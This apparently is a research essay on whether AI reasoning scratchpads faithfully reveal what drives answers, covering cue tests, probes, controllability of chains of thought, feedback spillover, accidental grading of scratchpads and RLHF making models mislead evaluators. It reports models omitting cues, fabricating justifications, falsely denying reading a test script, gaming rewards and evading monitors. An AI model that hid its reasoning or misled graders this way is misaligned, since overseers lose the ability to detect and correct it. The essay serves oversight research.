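A scratchpad that mentions more than the reply may still leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran the cue test on two reasoning models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong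 answers that a cue pointed to, and the models often invented arguments for those answers without mentioning the cue.

These rates are far below the 87.8% that Young found for scratchpads. Young tested more models, but his work extends Anthropic's and also includes DeepSeek-R1, so differences in how mentions were detected probably explain much of the gap. In another study, Young reports that changing the classifier alone moved measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. Comparing results from different cue tests is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether scratchpads have become more or less faithful from year to year.

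Zaman and Srivastava warn that low rates may also exaggerate the problem. Exame reports that they applied other measures of faithfulness to explanations that the cue test had marked as unfaithful. For some models, more than half of these explanations counted as faithful on the other measures.

A different kind of evidence doesn't depend on cues at all. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early a model has its final answer, and whether the scratchpad shows it. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B and used three methods at each point in the scratchpad:

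- A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, predicted the model's final answer.
- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues had done.
- A monitor, in this case Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text so far and judged whether it pointed to a final answer.

On easy questions from MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer from the first lines, long before the monitor could find it in the text. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence throughout.

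On hard science questions from GPQA, the probe and the monitor improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of each rose as the scratchpad went on. A difference near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as quickly as the probe could detect it. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the mismatch was smaller on hard questions but still present.

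Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the answer is settled early, but such reasoning needn't be meant for an audience. Most of R1's training didn't depend on how its scratchpad read, and the researchers point out that a reward for right answers does nothing to discourage long-winded text. Some of the reasoning may also be checking. The monitor looked for an announced conclusion, so a model that checked its answer before announcing it would look performative by this measure. The result does show that a reader of the scratchpad can't tell how early the answer was settled.

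Boppana and colleagues also found some evidence that second thoughts such as "Wait" are not only for show. In R1's responses to MMLU, backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration made up 4.5% of the steps in ordinary responses, compared with 2.0% in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On a question about Python, R1 was heading for the answer that fits version 2, then identified the question as being about version 3. The answer in its text and the probe's readings changed at around the same time. Boppana and colleagues write that such moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in belief, but a ratio of roughly two to one doesn't seem to support so strong a claim. Across models, they also found no reliable link in timing between a written second thought and a shift in the probe's readings.

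Many of the cue tests use MMLU, where a model may hardly need its scratchpad. The scratchpad may reveal more on problems that are too hard for the model to solve without writing the steps down, which are also the problems where an overseer has most reason to read it.

### Following instructions about each text

If a model can adjust its replies easily but its scratchpad only with difficulty, it is harder for the model to make its scratchpad look good to a reader. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (OpenAI, March 2026) measured how well models can adjust their scratchpads when asked. The researchers created more than 13,000 tasks by combining problems from existing tests with instructions about the wording of the reasoning, such as writing only in lower case or avoiding a certain word. They call the share of scratchpads that obey the instruction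 "controllability".

The current frontier models among the 13 tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models often understood the instruction, since they remarked in the scratchpad that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" (a logical operation), noticed that it had written it, and then wrote it four more times.

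The Decoder reports scores of 37.8% to 69.3% for replies. Its range for scratchpads is wider than OpenAI's, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scoring highest at 36.1%. OpenAI's upper limit covers only current frontier models, so it presumably excludes that older model. Even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet included, the highest scratchpad score was below the lowest reply score.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why models have so little control over their scratchpads. One plausible reason is that preference training has long rewarded replies for following instructions, while few developers have had a reason to reward scratchpads for this. The result is about how well models can control what they write. Young's models left a cue out of their replies without being told to, so good control can't by itself explain the omission. A scratchpad can also be unfaithful even if the model has little control over it, because a model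 can leave out a cue without trying to.

### Whether the scratchpad's advantage is shrinking

In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI concluded that monitoring the reasoning in a model's scratchpad could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but warned that this might not survive changes in training or further scaling. By late 2026, OpenAI's newest models no longer showed the low controllability that had seemed reassuring in March.

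Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. In scratchpads of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's score falls within the range that The Decoder gave for replies in March. Control gets harder as reasoning gets longer, so the March scores, which were not limited to short scratchpads, aren't a fair baseline. The rise across the three models is harder to attribute to length, because OpenAI compared them at the same length.

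In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) looked for causes by tracking two indirect signs of trouble: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. They found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase control. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

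In March, OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, reducing control more than tenfold over one training run. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The March run trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on mathematics. Such training rewards right answers, so a model could stop following instructions about wording without losing reward. It also tends to lengthen reasoning, as it did for R1-Zero, and longer reasoning is harder to control. A commercial model trains on a much wider range of tasks, some of which probably reward following instructions. If that habit carried over from replies to scratchpads, it would be feedback spillover. This explanation is a guess, but researchers could test it by training one copy of a model on mathematics alone and another on a mixture that rewards following instructions in the reply,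 then measuring control over the scratchpad in both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion about the trend from its own pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), covers the monitoring of actions as well as reasoning.

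Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models solved this way would take the same student about six minutes. Some of these figures appear in a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Models now need to write down their steps for fewer problems, which weakens one of the scratchpad's main protections.

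AISI also found that newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网 notes, the finding applies to explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

Better base models seem to account for part of the change. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity, which predict text more accurately, can consistently do more without written reasoning after further training. If so, the scratchpad will tend to become less necessary as models improve, even if developers never grade it.

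More text doesn't always help a monitor, either. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records, so it would be rash to generalise. The reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, which would mean that a scratchpad can persuade a reader even if it wasn't written for one. In other experiments, the reasoning sometimes exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

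The trend in ability is fairly clear, but its effect on what scratchpads disclose is not. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the November study found that models with more control over their reasoning were, in some trials, no better at evading a monitor. These figures also don't track the gap that Young measured. Finding out whether that gap is closing would require repeating his comparison on successive models from one developer, preferably with a judge instead of the word search and with replies long enough to mention something.

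Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor and more consistent with its reply. They rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output. This worked on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, and it also improved monitoring in models they had not altered in this way.

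## How pressure on the reply reaches the scratchpad

A developer who doesn't want graders' tastes to shape a model's reasoning can move the reasoning into a scratchpad and grade only the reply, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1's helpfulness reward. No score then depends on how the scratchpad reads, but training on the reply can still change the scratchpad. This effect, called feedback spillover, can occur because the same network writes both texts and writes the reply as a continuation of the scratchpad.

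### Two routes into the scratchpad

In 2025, the researchers who coined the term "spillover" found two routes for it by writing out the update that training makes. Let x be the prompt, s the scratchpad, y the reply and θ the network's weights. The model writes s with probability π_θ(s | x) and then y with probability π_θ(y | x, s). Training adjusts θ to raise J(θ), the average of the reward r(x, y). The reward doesn't depend on s.

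To do so, training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The probability of the whole output is the product of the two probabilities above. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

> ∇J(θ) = average of [ r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(s | x) ] + average of [ r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x, s) ]

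The first average is the scratchpad term and the second is the reply term. Both contain the full reward, so training on a high-scoring reply also makes the scratchpad before it more likely. Practical algorithms often subtract the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt, so that below-average outputs become less likely. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses an update of this kind that gives the scratchpad's tokens the same weight as the reply's.

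The scratchpad term provides the first route. Let R(x, s) be the average reward of all the replies that could follow a given scratchpad. The term then becomes

> average of [ R(x, s) ∇log π_θ(s | x) ]

On average, this is the update training would make if a grader had read the scratchpad and scored it R(x, s). The researchers call this conditional spillover because the reply is conditional on the scratchpad.

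Suppose half of a model's scratchpads mention the astronomer who favoured Saturn. When a scratchpad mentions him, 60% of the replies do too, compared with 10% when it doesn't. A grader deducts one point whenever a reply mentions him. The average reward is therefore −0.6 after scratchpads that mention him and −0.1 after the others, so training favours scratchpads that leave him out.

The size of this effect depends on how closely the reply follows the scratchpad. In the idealised model of strong training used earlier (β = 0.1), the share of scratchpads that mention the astronomer would fall from 50% to 31%. Some would still mention him because a reply that leaves him out avoids the penalty even when the scratchpad mentions him. If the replies had repeated the mention 99% of the time instead of 60%, the share would fall to about 1%.

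The reply term provides the second route, parametric spillover. This term adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, but the model uses the same weights to write its scratchpad. If g is the reply term, a small step of size η along it changes the log-probability of a given scratchpad by about

> η × ∇log π_θ(s | x) · g

This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles or one of them is zero, and nothing in ordinary training keeps them at right angles. A model that learns not to mention the astronomer in its replies may become less likely to mention him anywhere.

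### Tests on small models

The researchers looked for spillover in three environments, using small open models from Qwen. In each environment, the model earned a task reward for a right answer and lost points if its reply had a certain feature. They also measured that feature in the scratchpad, but did not penalize it there. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Task | Model | What the reply lost points for | What happened in the scratchpad |
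|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the answer to a puzzle by running a script that also contains the expected answer | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier" or, in separate runs, talk of reading the script | The model mentioned reading the answer less often, but still nearly always submitted the right one |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8 | Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared |
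| Answer a question using a hint, such as a professor's opinion | Qwen3-4B | Mentioning the hint | The model mentioned the hint much less often, but still took its answer from it |

The researchers randomised the expected answers in the first and third tasks, so the model couldn't reliably earn the task reward by honest reasoning and had to read the script or use the hint. When it kept answering correctly but stopped mentioning the script or hint, it must still have been using it. Whenever the reply's penalty fell and the task reward rose, the check also detected less of the penalised feature in the scratchpad.

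In an earlier version of the puzzle experiment, Qwen3-4B had to find the largest island of 1s in a grid, but the researchers had altered the expected answer. Early in training, the model wrote in its scratchpad that the script gave the answer as 7. Later, when another model was penalising talk of the script, Qwen3-4B just started counting the grid again in its scratchpad. In most outputs, it claimed in its reply that it couldn't read the script, even though it read the script in the same turn. This claim is persuasive justification, and the scratchpad no longer contained the information an overseer would need to expose it.

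The word penalties are weaker evidence. When the researchers penalised "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, the phrase almost disappeared from the scratchpad. But the model often called it "the answer" instead and wrote that the script expected 22, so a reader would still understand what it was doing. A model could learn to avoid one phrase in general without learning to conceal anything.

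After 10,000 training episodes, average accuracy was 82.6% with the penalty from the other model, compared with 93.8% without it. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, accuracy reached 87%, while the scratchpad's score for talking about the script fell to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Longer training may therefore allow a model to recover some of the lost accuracy while becoming less open about the script.

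The polynomial task is harder to interpret as concealment. The researchers showed the model how to use the product rule, which avoids writing out the expanded derivative, but the model didn't use the rule before training. If the penalty led the model to start using it, the expanded derivative would disappear because it was no longer needed, which would be a change of method rather than a failure to disclose one. However, the researchers also describe cases across their experiments where the model claimed in its scratchpad to use one method when it had clearly used another.

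They limit their claim to reasoning that the task didn't require the model to write out. The model could copy a number from a script without explaining where the number came from, so it lost little by leaving the explanation out. The results therefore don't contradict earlier evidence that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to write. They also don't show a model inventing a code for its scratchpad, which would be more serious because an overseer might then be unable to read the necessary steps too.

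### Closing the two routes

The researchers tested a separate remedy for each route. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo originally proposed the first, now known as "mind and face". One model, the mind, writes the scratchpad, and a second model, the face, reads it and writes the reply. Because the two models have separate weights, the reply term can't change the mind's weights, which closes the parametric route. The conditional route stays open because the mind can still learn to write scratchpads that help the face earn a high score.

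The second remedy, reward targeting, closes the conditional route by removing the penalty from the scratchpad's update. If the reward is r_task + r_penalty, the update becomes

> average of [ r_task ∇log π_θ(s | x) ] + average of [ (r_task + r_penalty) ∇log π_θ(y | x, s) ]

The model can then learn to reason better from the task reward, while the penalty acts directly only on the reply. But because the same weights produce both the reply and the scratchpad, habits learned in the reply can still appear in the scratchpad, so blocking both routes requires both remedies.

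In the puzzle environment, the two remedies together removed spillover and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial environment, they brought back most of the expanded derivatives at the same training reward. They worked less well in the hint environment, where each remedy preserved mentions of the hint in the scratchpad but reduced the training reward. With both, the model mentioned the hint in its scratchpad about as often as a model trained without the penalty, but its training reward was close to zero.

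It isn't clear why, because the training reward combines the task reward and the penalty. A value near zero could mean that the model stopped giving the right answer, or that it answered correctly but kept mentioning the hint in its replies. These failures would need different fixes, and a better-trained face might solve the second.

Mind and face also needs more memory and computation, because the developer has to keep two models in memory and the face has to process the scratchpad before it can start writing. In the early puzzle experiment, training took 30% longer for the same number of episodes. Even a simple implementation should need no more than twice the computation, and a smaller face could reduce that.

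Reward targeting is also difficult to apply to ordinary preference training, because a reward model usually gives a reply one score for correctness, tone and everything else. If a developer removed that score from the scratchpad's update, the scratchpad would have no reward to learn from. The experiments had a separate task reward, so the researchers could remove the penalty and still teach the scratchpad to produce right answers. A developer would need a separate measure of correctness, which is easy to get for mathematics but not for advice.

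### Scratchpads that don't follow the reply

Yan and Hewitt found that an overseer can also lose useful information when training changes the reply but leaves the scratchpad much the same. They rewarded replies for something other than what the prompt asked for and tested whether the scratchpads revealed this. They didn't penalise the models for disclosing anything.

Yan and Hewitt used three larger open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but replies that exceeded it earned a higher reward. In another, the model had to compare two responses that people liked equally, and it earned a higher reward for preferring the one written by Google's Gemini. In the third, the prompt specified correct code, but the reward went to code that passed only some of the tests. For comparison, they also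 trained copies of the models with rewards that matched the prompts.

By the end of training, the models with the mismatched rewards gave the unwanted kind of reply 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the copies. A language-model monitor read the prompt, a statement of the task's purpose and the scratchpad, and flagged only 18% of these cases. Some replies were three times the length limit, although the scratchpads were mostly about staying within it. On the coding task, some gpt-oss scratchpads shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

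The monitor couldn't see the replies. Anyone reading them would notice a reply three times too long, so the length result doesn't mean that oversight as a whole would fail. The Gemini result is more worrying, because a biased score can look reasonable on its own. A stronger monitor didn't catch more of these cases, since the scratchpads rarely discussed who had written the responses.

Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the contradiction between prompt and reward was the cause by removing the word limit from the prompt and training again. The average score on a combined measure of detection and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, was 0.21 with the limit and 0.19 without it. Results varied by model, and detection improved for gpt-oss-120b because its scratchpads listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long reply.

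Because the models mostly reasoned about the information in the prompt, Yan and Hewitt tried adding a description of the reward to it. After one training run, another language model compared high-scoring and low-scoring replies and proposed descriptions of what raised the reward. Yan and Hewitt kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then trained again from the start, showing the model the description in half of its attempts but updating it as if the description were absent. The model learned to write in its scratchpad what actually raised the reward, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%.

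This remedy requires a second training run, and it caused more false alarms on some correctly trained models. It also makes the model describe what training rewards in general, which may not be what decided a particular answer. A scratchpad that always mentions a preference for Gemini would help an overseer find the bias, but it could be unfaithful when the preference made no difference.

A further experiment shows how a scratchpad can raise the reward without explaining why. Yan and Hewitt had the original, untrained models write replies from scratchpads produced by models trained with and without the remedy. On the length task, scratchpads from models trained without the remedy listed many topics to cover, while those from models trained with it openly stated the goal. The untrained models exceeded the limit about as often with either kind. Conditional spillover would reward both kinds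 equally, because each leads to a long reply, but an overseer could see what the model has learned to do only from the scratchpads that state the goal.

Some training methods may make the reply more likely to change while the scratchpad stays the same. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. The model's reasoning didn't match its actions in a run with a KL penalty, which penalises drift from the starting model, but was faithful in a run without one. One possible explanation is that the penalty, if it covers the scratchpad as well as the reply, rewards scratchpads that resemble the starting model's even after the behaviour has changed. Two runs are too few to establish this.

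### Grading the scratchpad itself

Grading the scratchpad directly puts stronger pressure on it, because the reward becomes r(x, s, y) and can penalise a sentence that would never have appeared in the reply. Yan and Hewitt cite Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who used a monitor of the scratchpad as a training signal. The penalty could teach the model to keep misbehaving in ways the monitor couldn't detect. Baker and colleagues therefore advised against training scratchpads to look good.

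The danger is greatest when a model can get more reward by misbehaving but loses reward for writing about it, because training then favours misbehaviour that the scratchpad doesn't mention. If a grader reads the scratchpad but scores only a verifiable answer, the scratchpad's wording doesn't affect the reward, so the grader puts no extra pressure on it.

This distinction matters for several incidents in which developers accidentally exposed scratchpads to graders. In its April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the scratchpad in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

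*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes two earlier incidents. One error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw Opus 4's scratchpads, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. The post estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received, and could have built a fairly reliable check in a few weeks.

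A commenter on the post objected that the error probably made no difference, because the reward for an office task should depend on whether the model completed it. That may be true of some of the affected episodes. But Anthropic writes that the code sometimes included preference models, and these could have given lower scores to a scratchpad that described an intention to cheat.

Another commenter offers a rough comparison between two later models. The error affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8. According to the commenter's account of Anthropic's tests, this reduction made no significant difference to how well the model completed secret tasks undetected. This is some evidence against a large effect, but the two models also differed in other ways. Opus 4.8 may also have learned from the outputs of earlier models and could have inherited the effects of the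 error from them.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen scratchpads during part of the training of several recent models. OpenAI had found the problem by building a system to search past training runs for it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment of the evidence by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that the affected grader was used for 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

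OpenAI presented two main pieces of evidence that the grading had done little damage. Giving a grader access to the scratchpad had no easily measured effect on the scores it gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

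Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. The remaining concern is a rare but important effect. If the scratchpad mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader always penalised it, the model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood considered this kind of suppression plausible but unlikely, with a probability of around 3%.

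In that example, the penalty would affect about 15 in every million trajectories. (Redwood gives 150 in a million, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 15 in a million.) That could still be a lot of training. If the run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood suggests it might have, and the affected trajectories were of average length, they would contain about 150 million tokens.

OpenAI also ran experiments on how much direct grading it takes to change a scratchpad. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the grading didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood found this convincing for properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might learn to omit rare statements about its goals at a different rate, and the experiments didn't test that.

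### From small models to deployed ones

The incidents involved deployed models but affected only a small share of their training. Spillover can occur in every episode where the reward depends on the reply, so it could matter more overall even if its effect per episode is weaker. Redwood thinks it very plausible that spillover, or training on the outputs of earlier models, has affected monitorability more than OpenAI's accidental grading did.

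Mythos Preview's replies occasionally include text that resembles scratchpad reasoning. Anthropic is concerned that training that makes this text more user-friendly might also make the scratchpad more user-friendly and less likely to reveal secrets. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post on Anthropic's incidents, guesses that Claude models reveal significantly less of their reasoning in their scratchpads than OpenAI's models do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect put pressure on the scratchpads. He considers the blurred boundary between scratchpad and reply a likely source of that pressure, and the example reasoning that models imitate early in training another plausible one. He doesn't think the accidental grading is the main source.

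The small Qwen models may also have treated the scratchpad and reply as one continuous text, which would make parametric spillover unusually strong. A larger model that has learned to use the two differently might have less spillover. But size alone doesn't guarantee less spillover if the model sometimes reasons in its replies, as Mythos Preview does.

Ordinary preference training also applies a less focused reward than the experiments, which penalised one feature every time it appeared. A reward model responds to many features at once and may penalise an admission only in some contexts, such as when the admission reveals a broken rule, as Ferreira and colleagues found. If mentioning a professor's opinion sometimes helps a reply's score and sometimes hurts it, spillover could increase mentions in the scratchpad on some prompts and reduce them on others.

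Spillover seems limited in current reasoning models. In Young's tests, their scratchpads used cue words far more often than their replies did. If the effects of training on replies had fully carried over, the scratchpads should have looked more like the replies. A smaller effect is still possible, because nobody knows how often the scratchpads would have mentioned the cues without preference training.

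Young's figures for how often replies repeated a scratchpad's cue words also give a rough idea of how strong the conditional route is. Under the same idealised strong training as before, penalising every cue word in a reply would reduce the share of scratchpads containing a cue word from about 88% to 82%. This calculation treats a dozen different models as one and leaves out parametric spillover, so it isn't a forecast. But it suggests that conditional spillover is weak when replies are short and repeat little of the scratchpad.

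The small-model experiments therefore show that developers can't assume training leaves an ungraded scratchpad unchanged. They provide much less evidence about how far ordinary preference training has changed the scratchpads of deployed models. The effect is most likely to be large for remarks that a model doesn't need to reach its answer, that graders consistently dislike, and that its replies would otherwise repeat. An admission that the model broke a rule meets all three conditions more often than a step in a calculation does.

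A developer could measure the effect of the conditional route by running the same preference training on replies twice from one checkpoint, once with the preference score in the scratchpad's update and once without it. Both runs would need the same separate reward for correct answers, so that the scratchpad could still learn to reason. The effect would be the difference in disclosure between the two runs. A third run with separate models for the scratchpad and reply would help show how much the shared weights contribute.

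## What overseers lose when they read in-reply reasoning

Many people who rely on a model's reasoning see only the reply, not a scratchpad. What they lose when the reasoning in the reply is unfaithful depends on what they want to know. A grader compares or scores replies, and her judgments become training data. A user wants to know whether to rely on the answer. An auditor wants to know why the model gave that answer, perhaps because something has gone wrong or because a company wants to let the model make certain kinds of decisions. If the reply gives a sound argument that played no part in the model's choice, the argument may still help the user judge the answer, but the auditor may learn nothing from it about why the model chose that answer.

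### Graders and convincing mistakes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. For reading comprehension, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. They kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question. The model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, in which the model writes a program that is checked with an average of 34 tests.

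Both models had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate good responses, then applied reinforcement learning. They trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and one with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This stood in for human graders, who in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

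Then 35 experienced readers judged the reading answers, with the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the chance to run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and they didn't know whether a response came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
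|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken judgments overall | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in overall approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

The models hardly improved at either task. The paper's summary gives the increases in the first row as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. The relative increases were about 59% and 62%.

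After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points while their approval rate rose by only 6.0, so if the model's accuracy stayed about the same, they must also have rejected more of its right answers. Training with this reward model seems to have made the arguments a worse guide to both right and wrong answers. Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

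The evaluators' comments helped show what training changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with its answer. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, its invented quotations and statistics supported its choice, and its errors about cause and effect were subtler. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to testing them. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but often failed the evaluators' first test.

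In the published examples, the reading model gives its choice before its argument, so the argument can't have produced the choice. The experiment is therefore about persuasive justification and shows little about how grading affects reasoning written before an answer.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for correctness alone. These gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The reading version's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, as one would expect if the reward didn't depend on how the argument read.

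### Doubts about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. They thought the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

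The criticism is not settled. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the commenter disagrees. The commenter also used an AI model to search the original code. Its output listed truncated inputs and possible faults in the training algorithm, but the commenter had not checked these findings.

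Some of the weakness is visible without the code. A reward for passing two easy tests encourages programs that pass only easy tests, and evaluators who write easy tests will then approve them. Few developers would train a programming model that way today. The paper's title is broader than the finding that still holds, which is that people with time, pay and relevant experience approved many more wrong responses from these trained models than from the earlier versions. It is much less certain that ordinary preference training produces such models, and the one corrected rerun is evidence against it.

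Later work gives the general worry some support. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering matters most here because a grader who checks each sentence will find nothing false.

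### How a misled grade becomes a reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish between the right answers a developer wants, the answers human graders approve, and the answers a reward model scores highly. Errors pass from the graders to the reward model. Suppose graders approve a wrong answer because it quotes an impressive statistic that isn't in the passage. Their approval enters the training data as evidence that the answer was right. A reward model trained on many such approvals will give higher scores to answers with statistics, and the language model will learn to include statistics. If the developer then asks graders to judge the new replies, the mistakes will be more convincing than they were the first time.

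The more often graders approve wrong answers, the less a model gains by being right. Suppose graders approve 70% of right answers (an invented figure) and each approval earns one point. If they also approve 41% of wrong answers, a right answer earns 0.29 points more on average than a wrong one. If they approve 65% of wrong answers, the difference falls to 0.05, and rewarding right answers then gives little protection to the working needed to reach them.

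Wen and colleagues measured only one round of training, so this compounding is an inference. New grades can stop the cycle once graders recognize a trick. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. The cycle is more dangerous for mistakes that people keep missing. Developers also use human grades to decide whether a model has improved, and Wen and colleagues point out that spot checks by a developer's own staff may not help, since the same arguments can mislead the staff too.

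### Users deciding whether to rely on an answer

A user doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer if the reasoning helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies than when they saw no explanation. In the reading experiment, the trained model's arguments no longer had the inconsistencies that evaluators had previously caught. If preference training removes contradictions without correcting the answers, users lose one of the few warnings that seem to help them reject wrong answers.

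*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 people in each group.

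| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| R1's full scratchpad | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the scratchpad | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

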